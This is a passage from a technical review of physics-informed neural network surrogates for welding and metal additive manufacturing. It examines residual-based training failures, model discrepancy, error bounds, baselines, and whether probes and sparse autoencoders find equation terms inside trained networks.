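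The top edge of the wall could cause a larger error. Suppose the top row of metal and the row below it are at 800 °C, while the row above, which the torch has not yet printed, is set to 20 °C. With k = 30 W/(m·K) and 2 mm spacing, the conduction term is

30 × (800 − 2 × 800 + 20) / 0.002² = −5.85 × 10⁹ W/m³

This corresponds to cooling at 1,170 degrees per second, as if the wall had cold steel above it instead of air. The group could avoid the error by excluding unprinted points from the calculation, but the paper does not mention doing so.

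The one-second sampling interval is also coarse. In the test wall that the error tables describe, the torch travels at 0.6 m/min, or 10 mm per second, so it crosses five grid spacings between samples. Even at the slowest speed in the dataset, it crosses more than one and a half. A point midway between two sampled torch positions might warm by 600 degrees from one sample to the next, although the arc is 5 mm away at both moments and the heat source Q is small there. The finite-difference residual would then include a large temperature rise with almost no heat input to balance it.

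Because of these approximations, even the correct simulated temperatures could have a large residual. L_trunk and L_pde would then favour different temperatures near the arc. Hughes observed a similar mismatch in a related setting. As one of his networks trained, its data loss fell from about 10⁻² to 10⁻⁴, but its raw residual stayed around 10. He concluded that the reference simulation did not satisfy his simplified equation.

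An imperfect residual can still improve forecasts. The conduction term penalises sharp temperature differences between neighbouring points, so it discourages isolated spikes even if the rest of the equation is wrong. Tian and colleagues credit the physics with suppressing unphysical artefacts, but smoothing could have the same effect. They could check by comparing the residuals of the simulated and predicted temperatures. If the simulated temperatures, which are treated as correct, had no lower a residual than the predicted ones, a low residual would not be a sign of physical accuracy.

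### What the study does establish

The surrogate forecasts quickly and in detail. Its average error stayed below 0.035 mm in the z direction and 0.017 mm in the y direction for the test wall described in the tables, whose settings were not in the training data. The forecast period included the change from the 19th layer to the 20th, where the simpler networks were less accurate.

Tian and colleagues compare the 150 milliseconds a forecast takes with 4 hours for a finite-element simulation. However, the simulation covers the whole build, which lasts about 1,200 seconds, while the forecast covers 15 seconds. If the computing time is spread evenly over the build, simulating 15 seconds takes about three minutes, so the surrogate is still about 1,200 times faster.

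Handling temperature and displacement in separate networks may have helped more than the physics penalty. A recurrent network that mixed the two inputs from the start had an error of 0.0573 mm in the z direction over the first five seconds. The two-network version without the physics penalty reduced this to 0.0323 mm, and adding the penalty reduced it to 0.0261 mm. In the y direction, separating the inputs made almost no difference (0.0172 against 0.0168 mm). The designs also differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

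The evaluation lacks a useful baseline, which is the average error of a forecast that every point stays where it is. Most of a wall is already solid and may move very little in 15 seconds, so that error might also be small. Without that figure, it is hard to know how much the temperature history contributes. One test would be to give the trunk the temperature history of a different wall and leave the displacement history unchanged. If the forecast hardly changed, the model would be relying mainly on past displacement, and its predicted temperature would explain little.

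Using the surrogate on a real machine would require further work. It needs the displacement across the side of the wall at every past second, whereas the laser scanner in the group's experiments measured the final distortion. The reported errors are also differences from the simulation, not from measurements of a wall during printing. Tian and colleagues acknowledge this gap and plan to validate and improve the model with monitoring data.

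### Similar claims in other manufacturing papers

A weld penetrates fully when the molten metal reaches the far side of the plate. *A welding penetration prediction model for laser welding process* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that detects this from camera images. The network also infers a heat source and a temperature field from each image, and training penalizes temperature fields that violate the heat equation. According to the paper, this grounds the network's features in the welding process, so the features are "not merely correlational".

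The classifier works well with few labels, reaching about 96% accuracy with 200 labelled images, compared with 98.8% for a conventional network trained on about 2,800. During pre-training, accuracy rose from 83.15% to 94.55% as the group added components. They attribute all 11.4 points to physical constraints, although 2.1 came from image exercises such as predicting how far a picture had been rotated.

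The group does not compare the inferred temperatures with measurements, and two terms in its loss contradict each other. One applies the heat equation to the temperature field without a source, and the other includes a source. Both residuals can be zero only where the source is zero. The network estimates the source itself, so it could reduce the conflict by predicting a weak one. The group added a penalty to stop terms from shrinking towards zero during training, but this does not make the two equations compatible.

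Li, Liu and colleagues also present heatmaps for their network that highlight the molten pool and the keyhole, the narrow cavity that the laser opens in the metal. The conventional network, which has no heat equation, produced very similar heatmaps. The maps are reasonable evidence that both networks use relevant parts of the image, but they cannot show what the heat equation added.

The later study by Li, Mu and colleagues addresses one gap in the distortion surrogate by making stress and several kinds of strain named outputs. The group trained its models on four simulated walls and tested them on a fifth. The best model had an average stress error of 12.8 MPa. Named outputs are a clear improvement over an unnamed branch factor because an engineer can compare each one with the simulation.

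They also argue that learning plastic strain helps a network predict stress, because residual stress arises from accumulated plastic strain. A network that learned plastic strain and stress had a stress error of 12.9 MPa, against 17.0 MPa for one that learned elastic strain and stress. But a network that learned stress alone had an error of 12.8 MPa, so adding plastic strain brought no improvement. Learning all three raised the error to 20.0 MPa.

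The surrogate calculates the strains and the stress in parallel from the temperature history, so if an engineer corrected the predicted plastic strain, the predicted stress would not change. In the metal, a different plastic strain would change the stress.

*AFSD-Nets* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2024) models a process that deposits aluminium by friction, without melting it. It uses separately trained networks for heating of the tool, cooling of the tool and heat transfer into the part. The intermediate quantity, the predicted temperature at the tool's tip, is an input to the heat-transfer network, so changing it can change the predicted temperature of the part. Thermocouples in the tool and the base plate measured temperatures during a 30-layer build for comparison with the predictions.

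They take the linked simulation's accuracy as evidence that the networks captured the underlying physics. Accurate temperatures alone do not establish this, because each network is still an ordinary fitted function. But an engineer can measure the tip temperature, substitute it for the predicted value and see how the forecast for the part changes.

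## Does obeying an equation make a prediction right?

A predicted temperature can satisfy its governing equation almost perfectly and still be hundreds of degrees wrong. Training may converge to the wrong solution, the equation may leave out part of the physics, or engineers may use the surrogate under conditions that its training did not cover. Engineers can detect a training failure through calculations alone, but they need measurements from the real process to find missing physics.

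### A hot part that the network predicts is cold

Suppose a metal part starts 1,000 K above the surrounding air and cools according to

dθ/dt = −0.1 θ

where θ is the excess temperature (degrees above ambient) and t is the time in seconds. The solution is θ = 1,000 e^(−0.1t), which leaves an excess of 368 K after 10 seconds. For a predicted excess θ̂, the residual is dθ̂/dt + 0.1 θ̂.

A prediction that the part is always at ambient temperature has zero excess and zero slope, so its residual is zero at every moment. Its only visible fault is a starting value 1,000 K too low. *On the Role of Fixed Points of Dynamical Systems* (2022) points out that constant solutions like this one minimise the physics part of the loss, and that predictions close to them also have a small physics loss, so training can drift towards these solutions. *Comparison of Trefftz-Based PINNs and Standard PINNs Focusing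 on Structure Preservation* (2026) describes a heat-conduction network that converged to a nearly zero residual with temperatures far from the exact ones, and calls the problem "residual hallucination".

The loss normally includes a term for the starting value, but the physics term can work against it. Early in training a network may produce an almost flat curve. If its output is a constant c, the loss is

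(c − 1,000)² + λ(0.1c)²

which is smallest at c = 1,000 / (1 + 0.01λ). With λ = 1 the best constant is 990 K, and with λ = 100 it is 500 K. Measuring time in minutes, which leaves the physics unchanged, raises the cooling rate from 0.1 to 6, and the best constant for λ = 1 then drops to 27 K.

Building the starting value into the architecture does not remove the danger. Suppose the collocation points lie at whole seconds, and the predicted curve starts at 1,000 K with the correct slope of −100 K per second, then falls smoothly to zero within the first second and stays there. This curve satisfies the equation at every collocation point, so its training loss is zero, yet after 10 seconds it is 368 K too low. At half a second its residual is about −1,400 K per second, but no collocation point lies there.

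### Why early networks failed to train

The best-known early study is *Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks* (Krishnapriyan, Gholami and colleagues, 2021). One test used the convection equation, ∂u/∂t + β ∂u/∂x = 0, which describes a pattern moving at speed β without changing shape. The pattern was a sine wave, so the exact answer was known. The network's predictions had a relative error of 75% at β = 20, 90% at β = 30 and 96% at β = 40.

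The networks were large enough to represent the answer. When the group trained the same kind of network at a low speed and then raised the speed in stages, the three errors fell to 1%, 2% and 5%. Solving for one short time segment after another also helped, reducing the error from 94% to 2.4% in one problem that combined a chemical reaction with diffusion. Adjusting λ changed the errors but did not solve the problem.

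Researchers have proposed several causes, which can occur together. The residual often affects the weights much more than the starting and boundary values, so training barely corrects the network's errors in those values. Stiff equations combine fast and slow changes, such as a laser spot that heats metal in milliseconds and a part that cools over minutes. A training step that suits one may do little for the other. Sharp fronts concentrate most of the change in a narrow region, where few collocation points may fall. A network can also fit late times before it gets the early ones right, even though the late temperatures depend on the early ones.

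### What newer training methods fixed

In *FP64 is All You Need*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) blamed rounding for such failures and proposed a simple remedy, training with 64-bit numbers. Most networks train with 32-bit numbers, which carry about seven significant digits. L-BFGS, a popular optimiser, stops when its progress falls below 10⁻⁷, which is slightly finer than 32-bit numbers can resolve near 1, so it may stop too early. With 64-bit numbers, the average error on the convection equation at β = 50 fell from 69% to 0.6%. When the group continued training a failed network in 64 bits, its loss fell only slightly but its error fell steeply, so two networks with almost the same loss can differ greatly in accuracy.

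Andersen and Matsubara (2026), in *PINNs Failure Modes are Overfitting*, found that 64-bit precision was not enough. Training at that precision solved a wave equation with 10,201 collocation points but failed with 144. The residual was small at those 144 points and large between them, as with the plunging cooling curve. Training succeeded with the same 144 points after they added a penalty on how steeply the residual changes around each one. They also suggest computing the loss at fresh points as an easy diagnostic. In the failed runs, that loss stayed high while the training loss fell.

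Neither higher precision nor a different architecture works every time. He and Yuan (2026), in *Neither Precision Nor Architecture Alone*, trained plain networks on the fast convection problem from five random starts. None came within 5% of the solution in 32-bit precision. One did in 64-bit precision, and three others came close, with errors between 5% and 8%. A different architecture, with a penalty for disagreement between overlapping time segments, succeeded from three of five starts in 64-bit precision. But from one start, switching to 64 bits raised its error from 5% to 129%.

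The most accurate results come from von Bargen, Ebrahimy and Römer (2026), in *PINNeval*. They trained first with an optimiser called SOAP, then in 64-bit precision with a quasi-Newton method, which uses an estimate of the loss function's curvature. On a heat-equation benchmark, the relative error was about 10⁻⁸ after seven minutes. A larger network trained with SOAP alone reached 3 × 10⁻⁴ after 49 minutes. On a chaotic equation, the error fell from 4.5% to 0.7%, but on a problem with two mixing fluids it stayed at about 0.9%.

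PINNs can therefore now solve the standard test equations, but manufacturing problems are harder. The nine benchmarks contain no complex geometries, and *Coupling-Robust Accuracy in Multiphysics Physics Informed Neural Networks via Kronecker-Preconditioned Optimization* (2026) notes that SOAP's earlier record-setting results were for single equations with fixed parameters. In powder-bed fusion, heat, mechanics, fluid flow and light absorption all affect one another, and Depaoli and colleagues still count unstable training among the three main obstacles to using these methods.

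### When the lower residual belongs to the worse model

Engineers who train several networks may want to keep the one with the lowest residual. Musah (2026), in *Inverted model selection in physics-informed neural networks*, tested this way of choosing on pairs of networks that differed in one respect. One test system has the form of steady heat flow, and its networks output the temperature and its gradient separately. In each pair, one network's architecture forced the gradient output to be the gradient of the temperature output, while a penalty only encouraged this in the other network.

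The penalty applies to the heat balance, which uses only the gradient output, so a network can satisfy it with a gradient that does not match its own temperature field. In 23 of 32 pairs, the network with the penalty had the lower residual but failed to match gradient to temperature, while the network without the penalty passed all the checks. For a simplified fluid equation, the corresponding count was 30 of 32.

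Those rates depend on the penalty's weight, which Musah set at only 0.001. In a separate fluid problem, a network with a penalty weight of 1 still broke the link, but its residual was also higher than its partner's, so ranking by residual would have picked the right network. In both cases, the practical advice is to check the definitions and boundary values first and compare residuals only among the networks that pass.

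Musah built a preference for four vortices into a network, and its predicted flow passed even these checks, all of them. The fault appeared only when Musah removed the force that was supposed to drive the flow. A measure of the total swirl fell only from 0.601 to 0.569, so nearly all of the predicted flow came from the built-in preference.

### When the equation leaves something out

Even if training works perfectly in the cooling-part example, the model's cooling rate is 0.10 per second, while the real part cools at 0.12 per second.

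| Time | Real excess temperature | Predicted excess temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 1,000 K | 1,000 K |
| 5 s | 549 K | 607 K |
| 10 s | 301 K | 368 K |

The prediction has the right starting value and zero residual at all times, but after 10 seconds it is 67 K too high. Using more collocation points or 64-bit numbers would not change it. Inserting the real temperatures into the model's equation would leave a residual of −0.02θ, or −20 K per second at the start, so a ranking by residual would place the wrong prediction above the real temperatures.

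Statisticians call the gap between a model at its best and the real process *model discrepancy*. Kennedy and O'Hagan, in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models* (2001), gave it a term of its own. In simplified form,

measurement = model output + discrepancy + measurement error

In the cooling example, the discrepancy after 10 seconds is −67 K. The usual PINN loss has no discrepancy term, so training penalizes every departure from the equation. If the loss also includes good measurements, a large λ pulls the prediction away from them and towards the faulty equation.

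One response is to fit the cooling rate to the measurements. Suppose the real rate is 0.12, with 0.10 due to the base plate and 0.02 due to a stream of shielding gas, but the model includes only the plate. The fit gives 0.12 and matches the whole cooling curve, but the parameter labelled "heat loss to the base plate" is 20% too high because it includes the effect of the gas.

The error appears when an engineer uses the model to choose a different plate. If the new plate conducts half as well, the real rate becomes 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.07, and the excess after 10 seconds is 497 K. The fitted model matched the old data exactly, but it halves its whole rate to 0.06 and predicts 549 K, which is 52 K too high.

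Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan studied this problem in *Learning about Physical Parameters* (2014), using a simple machine and a model of it that ignored friction. When they ignored the discrepancy between the model and the machine, the estimated parameter was wrong, and extra data only narrowed the uncertainty around the wrong value. Adding a flexible discrepancy term gave good predictions within the range of the data, but it recovered the true parameter only when they also supplied realistic knowledge of how the discrepancy behaves. The cooling data have the same ambiguity, since 0.10 + 0.02 and 0.08 + 0.04 produce identical curves.

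### What heat models of welding and printing omit

Many heat models for whole parts treat molten metal as a solid that only conducts heat, but the liquid also carries heat as it circulates. Modellers often raise the conductivity of the melt to compensate, which is another case of a parameter making up for missing physics. Simple models may also leave out evaporation, the poor conductivity of loose powder, or the change in how much laser light the metal absorbs once it melts. Some ignore latent heat, although melting steel takes roughly as much energy as warming it by 300 to 400 degrees.

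Assuming that heat loss is proportional to the temperature difference can cause large errors when a part radiates heat. A surface at 1,500 K with an emissivity of 0.5, in a room at 300 K, loses about 143 kW/m² by radiation. It loses another 24 kW/m² to the air if the air removes 20 W/m² for each degree of difference. A proportional model can match the total with a coefficient of 139 W/m² per degree. At 500 K, that model predicts a loss of 28 kW/m², but the real loss is about 5.5 kW/m² because radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature. The model therefore cools the part five times too fast at 500 K.

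### New conditions and real machines

Penalizing a surrogate for violating a physical equation should help it outside its training data, because computing the equation's residual doesn't require a known answer. An engineer can therefore place collocation points at laser powers that nobody has simulated. This helps only if the equation still holds at those powers. If the higher power boils the metal and the equation ignores evaporation, the penalty trains the network towards the wrong temperature. Where there are no collocation points, the penalty has no direct effect.

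The experimental evidence is mixed. In Hughes's tests on unfamiliar settings, physics penalties improved a DeepONet trained on the full training set but worsened one trained on half of it. The improvement Tian and colleagues reported came from a single forecast. These results do not show that adding a physics penalty generally makes a surrogate safe to use for extrapolation.

A low error on familiar data also does not prove that a surrogate has learned how the process works. Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Can Data-Driven Dynamics Reveal Hidden Physics?*, trained several neural operators to predict waves, then calculated how strongly the output at one place depended on the input at every other place. For this equation, an exact formula gives the correct pattern of dependence. Two operators had errors of 2.77% and 3.00%, but the more accurate one depended on many scattered places that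 should have had no influence. The DeepONet failed to reproduce the wave pattern. None of these operators had a physics penalty, so the experiment does not show whether one would have helped.

A surrogate also inherits the faults of its simulator. If the simulator uses the cooling rate of 0.10, a perfect copy of it has zero error on held-out simulations but an error of 67 K on the real part after 10 seconds. Thiamchaiboonthawee and colleagues, Halilovic and colleagues, and Tian and colleagues all report their surrogates' errors relative to a simulation, so those errors don't include the difference between the simulation and the real process. When the engineers at Sioux Technologies checked early surrogates against operating data, they found that this difference can matter in practice.

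To measure the gap, an engineer has to run the machine, preferably at settings not used to calibrate the simulator. Agreement at the calibration settings is weak evidence, because the fitted parameters may be compensating for the missing physics there.

### Weak baselines

A weak baseline can also make a new method look better than it is. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism* (2024), McGreivy and Hakim examined 76 articles that claimed to beat a standard numerical solver and judged that 60 of them had used a weak baseline. For example, a network may look very fast compared with a solver running at a much higher accuracy than the network can reach.

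The same thing happens when researchers compare PINNs with one another. Several methods move collocation points towards places with a large residual, and their inventors reported that they did as well as random points or better. Von Bargen and colleagues repeated the comparison with an up-to-date optimiser and loss weighting. Three of the four methods they tried mostly did worse than fresh random points, and one of those three had five times the error on the heat equation. The test may be slightly unfair, since it used settings that the inventors had chosen for other optimisers. Even so, an improvement over a badly trained network may vanish once the network is trained well.

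A fair baseline for a manufacturing surrogate would be a plain network trained on the same data and tuned as thoroughly, ideally with physically meaningful inputs such as laser energy per millimetre. A second would be a coarse simulation that takes about as long to run as the surrogate. If the physics penalty still reduces the error on new settings over several random starts, the improvement probably comes from the penalty.

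### When a residual limits the error

For some equations, mathematics can turn a residual into a guaranteed limit on the error. Huseynov, Ahmadova and Bashirov (2026), in *Reliable Error Estimation for PINNs*, derive such limits for equations that involve only time. In the cooling example, if the residual never exceeds δ and the starting error is e₀, then

error at time t ≤ e₀ e^(−0.1t) + 10δ (1 − e^(−0.1t))

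With a correct starting value and a residual of at most 1 K per second, the error is at most 6.3 K after 10 seconds and never exceeds 10 K. For the prediction that the part is always at ambient temperature, δ is zero but e₀ is 1,000 K, so the formula gives 368 K after 10 seconds, which is exactly the error. The formula accounts for this error because it includes e₀, which the residual does not detect.

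The limit is tight because cooling makes old errors fade. In a self-accelerating process, such as a reaction that speeds up as it releases heat, errors can grow. If the sign in the cooling law were positive, the same residual of 1 K per second could produce an error of 17 K after 10 seconds and about 4,000 K after a minute.

Hsiang, George and Anandkumar (2026), in *Function-Space Certification for Neural Operators*, give similar limits on the error for fields that vary in space. For steady heat conduction along a bar of length L, the error is at most L²/8 times the largest residual, plus the largest error at the ends. The residual must be in kelvin per square metre, so a residual in W/m³ must first be divided by the conductivity. For a 100 mm steel bar with a conductivity of 30 W/(m·K), a residual of 120,000 W/m³ allows an error of up to 5 K. If the predicted end temperatures are off by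 2 K, the limit rises to 7 K.

*Prediction error certification for PINNs* (2025) likewise states that boundary errors can contribute significantly to the prediction error. Deguchi and Asai (2025), in *Reliable and efficient inverse analysis using physics-informed neural networks*, remove these errors by building the boundary values into the network's formula, even for parts with complicated outlines. In the bar example, this would bring the limit back to 5 K.

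These guarantees have conditions that an ordinary training report does not meet:

- The largest residual must cover the whole part. A list of residuals at sampled points does not certify the values between them, as *Pointwise Error Estimates for Numerical Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) stresses. Hsiang and colleagues' method calculates a limit that holds everywhere.
- The equation must be stable enough. Near a resonance, a tiny residual can accompany a large error, so the limit becomes too loose to use. *StablePDENet* (2026) derives limits for neural operators but acknowledges that it does not verify the stability assumptions for the trained model.
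- The measure of the residual must suit the problem. For an industrial heat-conduction problem, *Physics-Informed Deep Learning for Industrial Processes* (2026) tests the equation through weighted averages over the part. With the right measure of size, a smaller residual then guarantees a tighter limit on the true error. The usual average of squared residuals at points does not automatically have this property.

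Each of these limits bounds how far the prediction can be from the solution of the assumed equation. In the example with the wrong cooling rate, the formula correctly gives a limit of zero, but the part's real temperature still differs from the prediction by 67 K. An engineer who knows only that the rate lies between 0.08 and 0.12 can solve the equation at both values and report an excess between 301 and 449 K after 10 seconds. This interval is wide, but it contains the real excess.

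A large residual at fresh points is still a useful warning. If the grid is fine enough to calculate it accurately, the prediction disagrees with the assumed physics and the system should withhold it. Engineers can also look for missing physics by calculating the residual of measured temperatures. In the cooling example, this residual is negative and shrinks in proportion to the excess temperature, which suggests a missing heat loss. If turning off the shielding gas makes the residual disappear, the gas is the likely cause.

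Noise limits how well this works over short intervals. If each thermal-camera reading has a random error of 10 K, the slope between two readings one second apart has an error of about 14 K per second, almost as large as the effect. Over 10 seconds the missing heat loss adds up to 67 K, so comparing a longer forecast with the camera readings makes it easier to see.

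## Do networks trained on an equation represent its terms inside?

Some do. When a network has solved an equation whose solution contains a sharp front, researchers can recover individual terms of the equation from its hidden activations much more accurately than from networks that never learned the solution. It is less clear whether including the equation in the loss causes the network to represent these terms, and attempts to show that predictions depend on them have given inconsistent results.

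### Weights that look random

The weights are an obvious place to look for physics. When a conventional solver calculates heat flow along a bar divided into 100 points, it updates each point from its own temperature and those of its two neighbours. Written as a 100 × 100 matrix, this rule has only 298 non-zero entries, all on three adjacent diagonals. A hidden layer also multiplies its input by a matrix, so a network that had learned physics might have a similar pattern in its weights.

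Tucny, Durve and Succi (2025), in *Is the end of Insight in sight?*, looked for such a pattern in a PINN that predicts how a rarefied gas flows past an array of cylinders. The network had nine hidden layers of 100 neurons, and its loss combined simulated data with equations for the conservation of mass and momentum. The weights in the first and last hidden layers followed a bell curve centred on zero, like random numbers, and showed no evident trace of the physics.

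This is good evidence against the solver's pattern, which would have put 97% of the weights at exactly zero. But the distribution doesn't show where each weight sits in the matrix, so it cannot rule out other patterns. Tucny and colleagues argue that deeper inspection is unlikely to find order, because multiplying random-looking matrices gives another random-looking matrix. That conclusion is too strong, because networks start from random weights and training can coordinate small changes across them while barely changing their overall distribution. The group also examined only one network and did not study its activations.

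In a follow-up, *Deep Neural Networks as Discrete Dynamical Systems*, Ganguly, Ansumali and Succi (2026) trained a PINN on Burgers' equation from ten random starts. All ten runs reached nearly the same accurate solution, with an average error of about 0.002, but their weights were unrelated. For one pair of runs, the cosine similarity between corresponding hidden layers was within 0.02 of zero, where 1 would mean that the weights were the same up to a scale factor.

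The runs did have similar singular values, which measure how strongly each weight matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. But the values were even more similar for a version of the equation without viscosity, on which all ten runs failed. Similar singular values are therefore not evidence that a network has learned the right solution.

### How unrelated weights can carry the same quantity

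Two networks can have weights that look unrelated and still compute the same function. Reordering the 100 neurons in a hidden layer, along with their connections, leaves every prediction unchanged. There are about 10¹⁵⁸ possible orders, and most pairs of them would show almost no similarity if their weights were compared position by position.

A physical quantity can also be spread over several neurons. Suppose a and b are a temperature and a heating rate, both on a suitable scale, and two neurons compute

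h₁ = 0.8a − 0.3b  
h₂ = 0.5a + 0.9b

The weighted sum 1.034h₁ + 0.345h₂ equals the temperature a, apart from rounding, although neither neuron equals it alone and the four weights look arbitrary. Another training run might mix the quantities differently, and a different weighted sum would then recover the temperature equally well.

An analyst fits a linear probe to find such a weighted sum, then scores it. The scoring uses inputs left out of the fit (*Unboxing the Black Box*, 2025). For a physical quantity, the usual score is R², the share of the quantity's variance that the probe explains. An R² of 1 means the probe predicts the quantity perfectly, and 0 means it does no better than always guessing the average.

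The probe has to be simple because a flexible one, such as a large neural network, might itself calculate the temperature from traces of position and time that any layer contains. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) gives a similar reason for keeping probes linear. In its example of a planet's orbit, a probe that adjusted its weights over time might be more accurate, but the probe itself could be approximating the physics.

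### Why a high score needs a baseline

Even a linear probe can score well on an untrained network. If the network takes position and time as inputs and has 128 neurons in its last layer, those neurons compute 128 different smooth functions of position and time. The probe takes a weighted sum of these functions, which can match many other smooth functions, including a temperature field.

Null networks provide a baseline, so only the amount by which a trained network's score exceeds theirs is evidence of what training produced. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) demonstrated the need for such a baseline in language models in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They applied sparse autoencoders, a popular interpretability tool, to trained models and to models with random weights. In many settings, common measures of how interpretable the results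 were gave similar scores for both.

Shuffling the physical quantity among the grid points is a much weaker baseline. A shuffled temperature field is jagged, and smooth activations cannot match it, so almost any smooth quantity passes the test.

### Splitting activations into features

A probe can find only quantities that the analyst has thought of. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no such list. It is a small network that rewrites the activations h as a sum of learned directions:

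h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_D d_D + constant

The directions d₁ … d_D are the same for every input. The numbers z₁ … z_D are zero or positive and measure how strongly each direction is present. Training minimises the error of this reconstruction plus a penalty on the sum of the z values, which pushes many of them to zero. Researchers hope that each remaining direction, often called a feature or an atom, stands for one thing a person can recognise.

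*PhysSAE* (Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar, 2026) applied sparse autoencoders, probes and null networks to physics-informed neural networks. It used 512 atoms for a layer of 128 neurons. About 170 atoms were active at a typical point, more than the number of neurons, so the description was less sparse than one would expect from a sparse autoencoder.

Because the z values cannot be negative, a quantity that changes sign needs at least two atoms. Stress, for example, would need one atom for tension and another for compression. In a PINN for a moving quantum wave, the best single atom explained 35% of the variance in one component of the wave, and a pair of opposite atoms explained 79%.

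### Twelve equations and 36 networks

Patil and colleagues trained PINNs on 12 equations for diffusion, waves and moving fronts, with three random starts for each equation. Every network had five hidden layers of 128 neurons. They compared the activations with exact solutions or with separate, highly accurate numerical ones. They could not use the network's own output as the reference because it is a weighted sum of the last layer's activations, so a probe would recover it perfectly even if the output were wrong.

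The null networks for each equation were five untrained networks and 15 or 18 trained on other equations. A quantity counted as encoded only if its score exceeded the 95th percentile of the null networks' scores. In a first round with six equations and 25 physical quantities, probes passed this test for 16 quantities and the best single atoms passed it for 13.

The test was almost uninformative for the heat equation, where the starting temperature was a smooth bump that spread out over time. A probe recovered the size of the temperature gradient from the trained networks with an R² of 0.996, below the null threshold of 0.998. Poor training does not explain this result, because the PINNs had solved the equation to within 0.1%. The solution was so smooth that a probe could recover the gradient about as well from networks trained on something else.

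Burgers' equation is a harder test because its solution forms a steep front:

∂u/∂t + u ∂u/∂x = ν ∂²u/∂x²

Here u is velocity and ν is viscosity. The second term on the left, advection, steepens the front, and the diffusion term on the right smooths it. In the first round, probes on the last hidden layer recovered the advection term with an R² of 0.45 and the diffusion term with 0.66, against null thresholds of about 0.07. Probes on the third layer recovered almost nothing (0.06 and 0.03), so the terms became readable only near the end of the network.

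The group then tested the finding on three new equations. Before training any of these networks, they wrote five predictions and the scoring rules into their code and stored a timestamped record. This kind of pre-registration stops researchers from adjusting a test after they have seen the results. They predicted that:

- probes would recover every term at least 0.05 above the null threshold
- the terms would become more readable from the third layer to the fifth by more than in null networks
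- single atoms would follow the terms more closely than in null networks
- the size of the slope and of the curvature would also beat the null networks
- the size of the solution itself would not, because any network can represent it

All five predictions held, with 23 of the 24 individual checks passing. These are the R² values for the last hidden layer:

| Equation | Term | Trained networks | Null threshold | Formula from output |
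|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers, new starting shape | Advection | 0.993 | 0.558 | 0.84 |
| Burgers, new starting shape | Diffusion | 0.991 | 0.149 | 0.36 |
| Modified Burgers | Advection | 0.996 | 0.819 | 0.81 |
| Modified Burgers | Diffusion | 0.988 | 0.616 | 0.58 |
| Advection–diffusion | Advection | 0.999 | 0.763 | 0.96 |
| Advection–diffusion | Diffusion | 0.998 | 0.224 | 0.70 |

The last column reports an additional check, in which the group used a cubic formula to predict each term from position, time and the network's output. The formula predicted advection fairly well, so the output may account for much of that term's probe score. It predicted diffusion much less well, so the diffusion results are the strongest evidence that the hidden layer contains more than the output. The comparison is only a rough guide, because the formula had 20 adjustable parameters and the probe had 128.

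### Does the equation put the terms there?

These results could also come from the shape of the solution, whatever the loss contained. Suppose a front has the shape tanh(x), and a hidden layer contains three copies of it, one in place and the others shifted by 0.2 to either side. At x = 0.5 their values are 0.6044, 0.4621 and 0.2913. The heated-bar calculation from the start of the report then gives

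(0.6044 − 2 × 0.4621 + 0.2913) / 0.2² = −0.71

The exact second derivative is −0.73. A linear probe can obtain a good diffusion term from any layer that contains several slightly shifted steep curves. A network needs steep curves near the front to reproduce the front, whether or not its loss includes the equation. The network does not need the diffusion term to make a prediction, because the training software calculates that term by differentiating the output.

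None of the null networks had learned the same solution, so they can't show whether the diffusion term is readable because of the physics penalty or because the network learned the solution. A network of the same size, trained only on correct values of u with no equation in its loss, would test this. If the diffusion term were just as readable in that network, the physics penalty would not explain the result. This comparison matters most to an engineer deciding whether to build in physics for the sake of interpretability.

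Patil and colleagues also found that networks that failed to solve their equation lacked this structure. For a Burgers problem with a sharper front, where the average error was 30%, a probe recovered the slope with an R² of 0.54, below the null threshold of 0.82. The group therefore proposes using the method to diagnose what a PINN has learned. But the method requires an accurate reference solution, and comparing that solution with the network's output is enough to detect the failure.

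A label based on correlation can mislead. In a network that failed to learn a wave moving at speed 30, one atom had a correlation of 0.96 with x − 30t, the coordinate that moves with the wave. In the region studied, x ran from −1 to 1 and t from 0 to 1, so 30t accounted for nearly all the variation in that coordinate. With the effect of time removed, the correlation was −0.04, showing that the atom was tracking time.

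### What happens when researchers remove a feature

A readable quantity may not affect the prediction, so Patil and colleagues also removed atoms. They subtracted an atom's contribution from the hidden activations at each point, ran the rest of the network and compared the new output with the original.

Removing an atom from the last hidden layer adds little information. The network's output is a weighted sum of that layer's activations, so the removal changes the output by a constant times the atom's activity. An atom that is active at the front must therefore change the output at the front. Earlier layers provide a fairer test because the change passes through further non-linear steps.

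Removing an atom that followed a particular quantity changed the solution mainly where that quantity was large. In the fourth layer, about 49% of the change fell within the 20% of the domain where the quantity was largest, compared with 26% for other atoms with a similar overall effect on the output. An evenly spread effect would give 20%.

Removing atoms had a much less consistent effect on how well the network satisfied its equation. If an atom helps the network satisfy the equation, removing it should raise the residual more than removing a comparable atom. In the fourth layer, removing the matching atoms raised the mean squared residual about 3.5 times as much as removing the comparison atoms for the quantum wave, and about 2.2 times as much for the heat equation. There was almost no difference for Burgers' equation. For an equation that describes a spreading front, removing the matching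 atoms raised the residual only about a tenth as much as removing the comparison atoms. The heat result reversed in the fifth layer.

A more specific test was whether removing an atom linked to one term changed that term more than any other. It did in about half of the cases, no more often than for the comparison atoms. Patil and colleagues point out that every term depends on the solution u, so a change in u affects them all. Even so, an engineer could not use such an atom to control diffusion alone.

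The earlier example with two neurons shows why these interventions are hard to interpret. Suppose an engineer wants to lower the temperature reading, a, by 1. Lowering h₁ by 0.97 does this but also raises the heating rate, b, by 0.56. Lowering h₂ by 2.9 also works, but it lowers b by 2.67. The only change that leaves b unchanged is lowering h₁ by 0.8 and h₂ by 0.5, and finding it requires knowing how the network encodes b. With 128 neurons, far more combinations produce the same change in a, each with different side effects.

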